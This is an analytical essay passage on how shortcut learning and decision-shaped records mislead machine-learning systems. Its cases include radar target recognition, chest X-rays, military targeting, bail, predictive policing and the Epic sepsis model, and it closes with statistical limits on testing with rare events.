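In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) estimated how heavily networks that identify vehicles in radar images rely on background clutter. They divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter and calculated each region's Shapley value, a game-theory measure that divides credit among cooperating players. In effect, the calculation replaces all three regions with faint noise, then restores them in every possible order. A region's Shapley value is the average amount that restoring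 it raises the network's score for the correct vehicle. Clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit in eight networks, and in four of them it received more than the vehicle did.

A model can use the grass around a tank to help identify it. All the MSTAR scenes are flat grassland, but Li and colleagues note that the height, density and water content of the vegetation affect the radar echoes. They found that the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's differed between vehicle types, in nearly the same pattern in the training and test images. When they rescaled the ground so that this ratio no longer distinguished the vehicles, clutter (the background echoes) contributed less to the classifications. Large networks still made considerable use of it, apparently because the texture of the ground was unchanged. Removing the one cue that a developer has noticed may therefore leave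 others in place.

Peng and colleagues tried a broader remedy. They paired each training image with a copy in which noise or a blank area replaced the ground, and penalised the network whenever its internal representations of the two differed. After retraining, the six networks lost at most 4.8 points of accuracy when real ground from elsewhere replaced the original. The retraining lowered their accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.3 points. The method requires an outline of the vehicle and its shadow in every training image. It also worked less well when the ground became brighter relative to the vehicle. Raising the amplitude of the ground clutter by about 40% still lowered the accuracy of three of the retrained networks by 17 to 22 points.

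Researchers noticed these problems early. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR because of shared clutter. In *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) listed the background among the dataset's major flaws. They also pointed out that developers know the test images in advance, which makes the evaluation unrealistic. Yet more than half of the studies in this field still rely on MSTAR, according to Liu and colleagues, largely because there have been few alternatives.

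### A newer dataset with more scenes

Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. It contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: a city, a factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil. A drone recorded the vehicles from four depression angles. The published total is 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, so there are about 97,000 different images.

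More scenes did not remove the shortcut. In the dataset's standard test, Shaya's network identified 90.8% of vehicles from full images and 63.3% when a black square covered the vehicle, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. The square moved with the vehicle, so its position might have helped the network identify the vehicle, but a network given only the square's position scored 5.2%.

How Liu and colleagues collected and divided the images probably explains much of this. They moved the vehicles only occasionally between recordings, because of the time and cost, so a patch of ground could identify the vehicle on it. For the standard test, they randomly assigned 70% of all images to training and 30% to testing. The study uses this official split, although Shaya warns against such random splits because images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. A network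 may therefore have trained on the same patch of ground that appears in its test images.

A second official test avoids this by changing the scene. Developers train on the two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, and test on the city, the factory and the woodland. Shaya's network identified 96.8% of vehicles in held-out images of the training scenes and 22.8% in the new scenes. With everything outside the square blacked out, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8%, with gains in all three. With the vehicle blanked out instead, accuracy was 75.6% in the training scenes and 6.9% in the new ones. What the network had learned about the ground helped it in the training scenes but caused errors in the new ones.

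The shortcut explains only part of the failure. Accuracy fell by 74 points between the old scenes and the new ones, and removing the background recovered eight. One reason is that the target-only images still contain ground. The square is 80 pixels wide and the typical box around a vehicle is 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the visible area is ground or shadow. The vehicles also look different in the new scenes. Liu and colleagues describe how buildings and roadside trees can hide part of a vehicle from the radar, and how echoes from nearby trees can overlap it. Better masking would not restore the hidden parts.

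Liu and colleagues had already tested several networks under the same change of scene, and their results broadly agree with Shaya's. Eight networks that use the same type of image scored between 12.9% and 33.6%, and the highest-scoring one also learns to separate the vehicle from its surroundings. However, the exact scores depend a good deal on how developers train a network. A ConvNeXt model identified 4.2% of the vehicles in woodland in the official results and 20.0% in Shaya's.

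The official results also show which changes matter most. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt and the range for all eight networks.

| Change between training and test | ConvNeXt | All eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 96.0% | 76.4–96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4% | 65.7–89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 83.1% | 53.6–84.6% |
| Depression angle: from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% | 30.4–43.1% |
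| Direction of view: from a 60° arc to the rest of the circle | 21.1% | 14.9–29.0% |
| Scene: from simple to cluttered | 16.5% | 12.9–33.6% |

The training sets for the changed conditions were less than half the size of the one for the random split, so some of each drop in performance may be due to having fewer examples. But this cannot be the main reason for the worst results, because the networks performed fairly well on a new frequency band after training on a similarly reduced number of images.

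### Pretraining on radar images

Developers might hope that foundation models, a newer kind of model, would avoid the shortcut. Developers first train these models on a large general collection of data, then adapt them to a particular task. SARATR-X, a foundation model for radar, learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in parts that its developers had hidden. One might expect it to pay more attention to vehicles than a network first trained on ordinary photographs.

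Shaya found no sign of this. On full images from the standard tests, SARATR-X and ConvNeXt were almost equally accurate. When the vehicle was blanked out, SARATR-X was more accurate, by 79.2% to 73.3% on MSTAR and by 67.5% to 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. The difference appeared in all three training runs on both datasets. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts of radar images teaches a model a lot about the texture of terrain, but did not test this explanation.

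Shaya's conclusion that SARATR-X relies more on the background goes slightly beyond the evidence. The control shows that the model can extract more information from the ground when it has nothing else to use. In the new scenes, blacking out the background raised its accuracy by about nine points, from 16.8% to 26.1%, compared with eight for ConvNeXt, so the background harmed both models about equally. It is safer to conclude that pretraining on radar images did not solve the problem.

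The study is a recent preprint by a single author. It tests one foundation model with one recipe for adapting it, and Shaya enlarged the images to fit the model's input size, which may have affected the results. In the new scenes, Shaya's ConvNeXt did better than SARATR-X, but SARATR-X did better in the official results, so neither ranking is reliable. Repeated training runs gave very similar results, but they measure only the randomness of training, and there are only three new scenes. The code is public, and the MSTAR results agree with two decades of earlier work by other groups.

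### Gaps in viewing angle

When the Air Force recogniser that Simpson described went from an oblique view to one from almost directly overhead, other things changed too. Shaya's second experiment varied only the depression angle. Each network trained on 230 images of each vehicle type from ATRNet-STAR, divided equally among one, two or three of the four angles. Shaya then tested it at the angles missing from its training set. Because the total was always the same, adding an angle meant fewer images from each of the others.

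Accuracy was between 71% and 89% at the angles on which the networks had trained. It averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees away and 26% at 45 degrees away. The official results for networks that trained only at 15 degrees are similar, although the training set was nearly three times as large. ConvNeXt scored 63% at 30 degrees, 45% at 45 degrees and 21% at 60 degrees, compared with 55%, 41% and 22% for Shaya's network. More images from the same angle evidently did little to make up for the missing angles.

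The gap between training and test angles only roughly predicts performance, because steep angles are harder than shallow ones. A network trained at 45 degrees scored 47% at 15 degrees and 42% at 60 degrees, although 60 is much closer to 45. Shaya suggests that shadows and the main points of reflection change fastest at steep angles, which would explain the difference, but has not tested this.

Shaya also reports that training at more angles did not help when the distance to the nearest training angle stayed the same. When that distance was 15 degrees, accuracy averaged 58% after training at one angle and 56% after training at three. This is consistent with the robot experiments, in which varied environments improved performance even when the total number of demonstrations stayed the same, because variety helps mainly by shortening this distance.

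Shaya's figures imply that, if all four angles are equally likely, a network does better when its training images are spread over several angles. Training only at 45 degrees, the best single choice, gives an average of about 63% and a worst result of 42%. Dividing the same number of images among 15, 45 and 60 degrees gives an average of about 72% and a worst result of 68%. Developers should therefore collect images at several angles unless they know the angle at which the network will be used, in which case they should collect images as close to it as possible.

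### When some vehicles are missing at one angle

A missing angle is a gap in coverage and need not involve a shortcut, since the vehicle looks different from that angle. Shaya's third experiment shows how a shortcut can arise when the angle is missing for only some vehicle types. Military recognition systems compare what they see with a library of reference images, which is rarely complete. To imitate an incomplete library, Shaya gave a network images of 30 vehicle types from both 15 and 60 degrees, and images of the other ten types from 15 degrees only. Every type had 230 images in total. Shaya repeated the experiment with different groups of ten until each of the 40 types had gone without 60-degree images once.

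The network identified 9.0% of the missing types at 60 degrees, compared with 22.4% when it had no training images of any vehicle from that angle. The missing types had the same number of images from 15 degrees in both cases, so adding images of other vehicles made the network worse at recognizing the missing types. The effect was smaller when the two angles were closer. Accuracy on the missing types fell from 41.0% to 28.7% with a gap of 30 degrees, and from 71.0% to 68.6% with a gap of 15 degrees.

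The likely reason is the same as for the tank on gravel. The training set has no images of the ten missing types from 60 degrees, so the general look of a steep-angle image becomes evidence that the vehicle is one of the 30 types the set does include at that angle. At 60 degrees, the network misidentified 89.5% of the images of missing types as one of those 30 and only 1.5% as another missing type.

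An ordinary test might not reveal this. The network identified 68.6% of the 30 complete types at 60 degrees, so a developer who tested only on vehicles in the library would think it worked reasonably well at that angle. Shaya describes the errors as confident misidentifications, but the paper reports only which vehicle the network selected, not its confidence, and the network had no "unknown" option.

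Shaya proposes a simple safeguard. Operators normally know the angle of an image, so software can compare it with the angles in the library for each candidate vehicle and send the image to an analyst if the difference is large. If the software checks only the vehicle that the network has named, it will miss almost all the errors in this experiment, because the library contains images of that vehicle from 60 degrees. If it checks every vehicle that might be present, it will send every image from 60 degrees to an analyst until someone adds the missing images to the library. That may be the right choice when a mistake could kill someone, but it makes the network useless at that angle.

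### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

Hospital records can create the same kind of link, because hospitals differ both in their equipment and in how ill their patients are. Geirhos and colleagues summarise a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of a program that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays. It did well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data and surprisingly badly on X-rays from others. The program could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from, for example from a metal token that staff place in the picture. Pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, so identifying the hospital was enough to predict pneumonia reasonably well.

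A program can appear to detect pneumonia when it only distinguishes between hospitals. In an invented example, hospital A contributes 5,000 X-rays, 40% of which show pneumonia, and hospital B contributes 5,000, 2% of which do. A program gives every patient from A a high score and every patient from B a low one, whatever their lungs look like. Researchers often judge such programs by how often a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, counting ties as half. About 95% of the sick patients but only 38% of the healthy ones come from A, so the program achieves 79% on this measure. Within either hospital, all patients get the same score, so it achieves 50%, the same as chance.

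The 79% figure does not help a doctor, who already knows which hospital the patient is in. It would also hold up in the usual test on held-back X-rays from the same two hospitals. Calculating the result separately for each hospital would expose the problem in this extreme case. A real program probably learns something about lungs as well, so its results within each hospital would be better than chance but worse than the combined figure.

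Covering up the metal token might not be enough, because the network could recognise the hospital from other traces, such as the way its machines process images. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that radar networks still used the texture of the ground after its brightness had stopped being informative. If hospitals A and B had contributed sick and healthy patients in the same proportions, recognising the hospital would not have helped the network predict pneumonia.

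## How records of past decisions pass old practice to a model

The radar networks learned from patches of grass because of where someone had parked the vehicles. Records of decisions can mislead a model even without an accidental cue like that. When an analyst approves or rejects a target, a judge jails or releases a defendant, or a doctor orders a test or a treatment, the decision affects which cases enter the records, which labels they get, and what happens to the people involved. A model trained on these records learns about the world as those decisions shaped it, so its predictions can be wrong when someone uses it to make the decisions differently.

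### Targets without non-targets

In May 2021 Israel fought an eleven-day war in Gaza against Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its military used machine learning to look for patterns typical of command posts and rocket launchers, and analysts reviewed the candidates. *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), published by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), reports that the military had no data to teach its algorithms what is not a target, because it had not kept records of candidates that analysts examined and rejected.

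The report is by retired senior American officers who travelled to Israel and spoke to senior officials. They praise the system in the same passage, so they had little reason to invent a weakness. But they do not say which algorithms lacked the data or who told them so, and the military may have changed its practice since.

To see how the missing records affect a model, suppose that a region has 10,000 buildings, that 200 of them hide rocket launchers, and that the military knows about 50 of those. Developers can use positive-unlabelled learning, which trains a program to tell the 50 known sites from the 9,950 unlabelled buildings. Most of the unlabelled buildings have no launchers, but 150 are launcher sites that nobody has found.

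Charles Elkan and Keith Noto worked out in 2008 when this succeeds. If the known sites are a random sample of all the launcher sites, then for any kind of building:

chance of being a known site = c × chance of being a launcher site

Here c is the fraction of launcher sites that the military knows about, 50/200 or one quarter. Because c is the same for every building, the program can rank buildings correctly from most to least suspicious, but turning the ranking into probabilities requires c. Suppose 10% of buildings with a certain combination of features are known sites. If c is one quarter, 40% of such buildings hide launchers. If the region had only 100 launcher sites in total, c would be one half and the figure would be 20%. The military's 50 records would look the same in both cases, so the military cannot tell from them whether six or eight out of ten alarms would be false. Statisticians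 can estimate c, but only with further assumptions, for example that some kinds of building always hide launchers.

The known sites are also unlikely to be a random sample. Analysts find the launchers that their sensors and informants can reach, perhaps those near main roads, and a program trained on these will learn what findable launchers look like. Records of rejected candidates would help most with buildings that resemble launcher sites. A typical unlabelled building is a house, which is easy to tell from a launcher site. A workshop with long metal pipes in the yard is harder to tell apart, and an analyst would have examined it and ruled it out. Without those rejections, the program has no examples of harmless buildings that look suspicious.

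JINSA also describes a "virtuous cycle" in which the algorithms learned from existing data and became faster and better at finding similar patterns, and so found more targets. Finding more targets does not show that the algorithms became more accurate. If the military saves only approved candidates, its training data show only what earlier targets looked like, and no one can use them to calculate how often the algorithms were wrong.

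### Who counts as a positive example

The positive labels also record decisions. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a February 2023 presentation by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that uses positive-unlabelled learning to rate people by their suspected links to a militant group, and said Israel first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender, which the Israeli military reportedly used to propose people as targets, or another tool based on the same technology. It says the method relies largely on guesswork. This slightly overstates the problem, since the method is sound when its assumptions hold, but it is hard to see how known militants could be a random sample of all militants.

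Most public claims about Lavender's training come from an April 2024 article in the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on unnamed intelligence officers. Meyer (2024) summarises it for Fortune in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, writing that developers used photos, phone data and social connections to train Lavender to recognise characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad operatives. The training data also included some civil defence workers. A source who worked with the training team said some of the data came from staff of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, "who aren't considered militants" (GZERO Media). Lavender then reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets.

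The Israeli military denies using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives who may be attacked. Meyer notes that Fortune could not verify the sources' accounts. Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argues that the two accounts partly agree, because a database that automatically selects people who match a profile can become a list of recommendations if officers are in a hurry. In a reply on the same page, a former military lawyer criticises Elliott for relying on unnamed sources. The presentation makes it harder to accept "simply a database" as a full account of Israel's tools, but it doesn't show whose records trained Lavender.

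Rescue workers and ministry staff on a Hamas-run payroll may share group chats, workplaces and contacts with fighters. If the report about civil defence workers is true, a model trained with some of these employees labelled as operatives will learn that such connections indicate a fighter, and will give high scores to other rescue workers as well. Random labelling errors tend to cancel out as a dataset grows, but errors caused by a broad definition do not, because the same definition produces the new labels.

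A test may miss the problem for the same reason. The officers reportedly knew that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. According to +972, this figure came from manually checking whether several hundred people were affiliated with Hamas. If the checkers counted ministry staff as affiliated, they would have marked many of these cases as correct. Even if the 90% figure is accurate, a 10% error rate on a list of 37,000 people means 3,700 people were wrongly listed.

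### Outcomes known only for some cases

The analysts in Gaza made judgements that somebody could have saved, but often a decision prevents anyone from learning the outcome. A judge who jails a defendant until trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court. A bank doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this the selective labels problem. Earlier decisions determine which outcomes are known, and the people who made those decisions may have had information that is not in the records.

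Suppose a judge sees 200 young defendants, half of whom have relatives in the courtroom. The judge takes this as a good sign, but the court's database does not record it. The judge releases these 100, and ten miss their court date. The judge jails the other 100, half of whom would have missed theirs. In the database, young defendants who were released missed court 10% of the time, so a model trained on it will estimate young defendants' risk of missing court at 10%. If a court relied on the model and released all 200, 60 would miss court, or 30%. A test on held-back cases would not reveal the error, because outcomes are known only for the defendants the judge released.

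*The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a way to test such a model by comparing judges who differ in leniency. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, and the court assigns cases at random, so both see similar people. Researchers take the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and remove the ten whom the model rates as riskiest. They already know whether the remaining 80 missed court, and can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If fewer of the model's 80 missed court, its selection was better than the strict judge's. The method can test only a model that is stricter than the most lenient judge, because nobody knows whether the ten defendants whom that judge jailed would have missed court if released.

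In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this to several hundred thousand cases from New York City. Their algorithm did better than the stricter judges. They also simulated replacing the judges with an algorithm, and estimated that this could cut what they call crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. The simulation's results are less certain than the comparison between judges, because it had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. Still, the study shows that a dataset with selective labels can be useful if different people made the decisions and chance determined who decided which case.

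### How patrol records can reinforce themselves

In policing, the missing outcomes depend on where officers go. Police know about a burglary because a victim reports it, but they mostly learn about drug offences by looking for them. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, studied what happens when a program uses such records to decide where officers should look next. They took police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, and ran them through a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police forces. For comparison, they estimated where drug users lived from a national health survey and data on the city's population.

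Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times as common in a few mostly non-white and low-income areas as elsewhere. The algorithm would have sent patrols back to those areas, targeting Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. Lum and Isaac then assumed that patrols would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. When they added these crimes to the data, the algorithm predicted still more crime in the same places.

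The study was a simulation, since Oakland's police did not use the program. The survey measured drug use, while police may be looking for dealers, who could be concentrated in fewer areas than users. PredPol also said its product did not use drug offences. The study therefore shows only what such an algorithm does with records of this kind.

Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of drug crime, and a patrol finds one offence a day wherever it goes. Because of past patrols, the records contain 60 offences from North and 40 from South. If a department divides its one patrol's time in proportion to recorded offences, the patrol will spend about 60 of the next 100 days in North and 40 in South. The records will then contain about 120 offences from North and 80 from South. North still accounts for about 60%, so the new data appear to confirm the old pattern, although both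 districts have the same amount of drug crime.

The result is worse if the department always patrols the district with more recorded crime. After 100 days the records contain 160 offences from North and 40 from South, so North's share has risen to 80%. After 900 days it is 96%. The patrol never visits South, so it never collects the evidence that could correct the mistake.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses the proportional rule by comparing the records to an urn of coloured balls. Each day the department draws a ball, puts it back, patrols the district of that colour, and adds another ball of the same colour if it finds a crime. When crime rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols depends on the starting records and early luck. When the rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets nearly all the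 patrols. Suppose a patrol finds an offence on 50% of days in North and 40% in South, so that North's fair share of patrols is about 56%. If North starts with 60%, its share will reach about 70% by the time North has 600 recorded offences and 79% by the time it has 6,000, and will continue towards 100%.

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a correction. The department adds each offence that patrols find to the data with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the example with equal crime, patrols find about 60 offences in North, and the department adds 40% of them, or 24. They find about 40 in South, and it adds 60% of them, also 24. The two districts contribute equally, so North's share of the records moves towards the true 50%. Like the survey weights of Horvitz and Thompson, the correction offsets each district's chance of a visit. It fails for a district that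 gets no patrols, because there are no offences to add. Ensign and colleagues found that offences reported by residents weaken the loop but do not remove it.

Evidence from policing is more reassuring, though narrower in scope. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analysed a trial in Los Angeles in which officers received patrol maps made by either an algorithm or human analysts, chosen at random each day. The proportions of arrests by racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. But the analysts also worked from past crime records, so the trial cannot show whether both sets of maps repeated an older pattern. It also did not last long enough, or follow the data closely enough, to rule out a slow feedback loop like the one in the urn.

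### When good treatment makes a patient look safe

In medicine, the decision often changes the outcome. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that doctors knew pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

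Suppose that doctors send asthma patients to intensive care, where 5% die, but that 15% would die with ordinary care. Other patients receive ordinary care, and 10% die. A model trained on these records will predict a lower risk of death for asthma patients, which is correct as long as doctors go on treating patients as before. If a hospital uses the same model to choose whom to send home, it will choose the asthma patients, who most need hospital care.

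The researchers noticed the rule because one of their models was easy to read. Their most accurate model, a neural network, gave a patient who died a higher risk score than one who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method. They chose logistic regression because the network had probably learned the same rule about asthma, and perhaps others that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later used a more readable type of model, about as accurate as the network, on data from 14,199 patients. It also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Doctors could examine each effect and remove those that came from treatment. This depends on someone recognising the effect as implausible, which is easier for asthma than for an unfamiliar combination of test results.

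Medical records also reflect decisions that doctors make before any treatment begins, such as whether and when to order a test. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was linked to the patient's chance of surviving for three years. They could compare the timing of tests with their results for 174 tests. For 118 of these, the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last test) predicted survival better than the result did. Timing can be informative because, for example, a blood test at three in the morning usually means that someone is worried about the patient.

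Timing is useful for predicting survival in those two hospitals, but a model that relies on it partly reflects what doctors already suspect. The model may also stop working if a hospital changes its routine, for instance by moving all blood tests to the early morning.

### The Epic sepsis model

The same question applies to a widely used commercial product. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that regularly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives. The model's developers trained the first version on about 405,000 hospital visits. Epic reported in its own documents that the model ranked patients correctly between 76% and 83% of the time, on the measure described above.

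Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher risk score to the patient with sepsis only 63% of the time. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis but raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

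Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. But clinicians who suspect an infection often order a blood culture and start antibiotics before that point, and these steps go into the record from which the model calculates its score. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) therefore asked how well the model predicts sepsis before clinicians show signs of suspecting it. They used about 77,000 hospital stays at the same institution, about 5% of them with sepsis.

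The model's measured accuracy depended greatly on which scores Kamran and colleagues counted. With scores from the whole stay, including those after sepsis had begun, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. With only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, accuracy was 62%, close to Wong's result. With only scores from before clinicians had begun to act, it fell to about 50%, no better than chance. At this hospital, most of the model's apparent accuracy came from scores calculated when the staff already suspected sepsis, so an alert would have added little to what they knew.

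Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, instead attributes the Michigan results to the hospital's records. He argues that they were incomplete and inconsistently coded, so a clinician working from them would have had the same trouble. Poor records may have contributed, but Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy and did not establish the cause. Santoro's explanation also does not account for the drop from 62% to about 50%, since both calculations used the same records.

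Epic began to replace the model in 2022. According to reporting by STAT, a health news outlet, the second version uses a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and relies less on orders for antibiotics. Epic also recommends that hospitals train the new version on their own data before using it. These changes address the weaknesses that Wong and colleagues criticised. The Michigan figures all describe the first version, and training on local data may still teach the second a hospital's own habits of testing and treatment, so hospitals should repeat Kamran's comparison on the new version.

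### An outdated entry in a targeting database

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles struck Shajareh Tayyebeh, an elementary school in the city of Minab. Estimates of the death toll range from just over 150 to nearly 200, and most of the dead were children. The US targeting database still listed the building as part of a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

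This case concerns reference data, the facts that people or software look up when they make a decision, rather than training data. Santoro makes this distinction and says that a human operator would have reached the same conclusion from the same database. The case is still relevant because the entry was also a past decision that remained in place after circumstances changed, and because the reporting shows in unusual detail how a correction can fail to reach the people who need it.

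The classification had once been reasonable. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, satellite images from 2013 show the school inside the military compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance. An analyst commented on the changes in 2019, according to a Bloomberg report carried in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), but used a digital tool that was not connected to the official database, MIDB. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to type in changes, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

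The military's priorities also determined which entries were out of date. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a CNN report that analysts updated mobile and more threatening sites first and left fixed sites largely unchecked. The Los Angeles Times article describes similar gaps elsewhere. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data on Syria, where US forces had little experience, were 10 or 20 years old. The most important entries on North Korea took more than a year to update after relations worsened in 2017.

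Santoro's claim that a human would have made the same mistake is right for someone who looked only at the database entry, but less certain for someone with time to check. CNN's sources said the targeting system carried warnings that some records were outdated, and that commanders approved some strikes anyway to save time. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes commercial satellite images from 2018 showing painted walls, a football pitch and children's play markings. It also reports that some staff expected Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources, to detect old or conflicting information. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned, and Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data.

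These accounts rest mostly on unnamed officials. The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that the Pentagon had still not released its own report in October 2026 and that officials intended to wait until after the elections.

An outdated entry in a reference database endangers the people at one address, but in a training set it could also affect how a model classifies other sites. If developers used the database to label satellite images, the picture of a walled yard with a football pitch would be labeled a naval facility, and a model might learn to classify similar sites the same way. One such label among thousands would have little effect. But if the military had left a whole category of fixed sites unchecked, there could be enough similar wrong labels for a model to learn from them.

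### What better records can repair

Better records would solve some of these problems cheaply. A military can save each rejected candidate with the analyst's reason, and can label fighters, police and rescue workers separately instead of calling them all operatives. A hospital can record when clinicians first suspected an illness, so developers can leave out later data. A police force can log where all its patrols went, including those that found nothing, which Ensign's correction requires. In the Minab case, linking two databases might have been enough, since an analyst had already seen what had changed.

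Keeping better records of this kind mostly improves future data. If the Israeli military did not keep records of rejected candidates, analysts would have to review old intelligence again to recreate them. A rejection is also only an analyst's opinion, so a model trained on rejections will learn analysts' mistakes along with their correct judgements.

When a decision prevented the outcome from being seen, someone has to make a new observation. Improving the court's database will not show how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, and correcting patrol records will not reveal crime in a district that officers never visit. A bank can lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject and see who repays. A police force can send a few patrols to places chosen at random, or survey residents about crime. A hospital cannot ethically withhold intensive care from asthma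 patients to measure their untreated risk, so it must rely on medical knowledge or on differences between doctors, as Lakkaraju and colleagues did with judges. A military cannot attack candidate targets it rejected to find out whether its analysts were right, but it can watch some of them for longer, or return to the sites it did strike and check what was there.

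## Training a system when real examples are scarce

Better records help only when there is something to record, and in many high-stakes fields there is very little. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), by the American think tank SCSP, lists the rarity of wars and other geopolitical crises among the main obstacles to predicting them with AI, and adds that in some regions nobody may collect the relevant data. In combat, the other side also hides its vehicles and sets out decoys. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders that deception and the availability of sensors both skew the data that forces do obtain.

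Other examples exist, but developers cannot access them. Privacy rules protect patients' records. Military records are often classified. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), by the Canadian research institute CIGI, explains that allies, services and contractors each hold fragments in different formats. Some armed forces have also struggled to digitise records of older operations. Much data is never saved. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that US warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, of which the navy keeps a minuscule share.

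### How little a clean record proves

When real examples are scarce, a system is hard to train and even harder to test. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate at which the system would pass all n trials at least one time in twenty. That rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article.

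Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 10%. If one of the thirty fails, the upper limit rises to about 15%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 trials without a failure. For a recogniser of missile launchers, that means 300 images of launchers, and if one aerial image in a thousand shows a launcher, a tester would have to search about 300,000 images to find them. The trials must also be independent and resemble future use. Thirty images of the same launcher on the same afternoon are equivalent to far fewer than thirty independent trials.

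With no trials at all, the upper limit on the error rate is 100%. This is the case for nuclear attack warning, because no country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles. A program that always answered "no attack" would have been right every day since the first such missile entered service. Peacetime provides evidence about false alarms but none about missed attacks. Even the evidence about false alarms is limited, since by the rule of three, thirty years without one are compatible with a true rate of one every ten years.

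Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025) reports a debate on whether the United States should use AI to help interpret warning data, though neither side wanted a computer to decide on a launch. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that it should, because a missile takes at most half an hour to arrive and software that classifies objects and works out flight paths faster would give the president more time to think. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that wrote its policy on autonomous weapons, replied that no training set for nuclear war exists and that AI systems adapt badly to anything outside their training data. He also feared that a program might work well through years of peace, gain officers' trust, and then fail in a crisis.

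Mineiro and Scharre were partly talking about different tasks. Mineiro's case is reasonable for flight paths, because a missile's path follows from physics and test launches provide real examples of it. According to SIPRI (2024), missile early-warning systems rely on rule-based AI, in which developers write the rules themselves and so need no examples of attacks. Scharre's case is persuasive for judging whether a set of launches is an attack, as Stanislav Petrov had to do on 26 September 1983. A Soviet satellite system reported five incoming missiles, and the report passed the prescribed checks. Petrov, the duty officer, thought it unlikely that the Americans would attack with only five missiles and correctly judged that the alarm was false, according to bidt, a Bavarian research institute. He was reasoning about what an attacker would want, which he could not have learned from records of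 past attacks.

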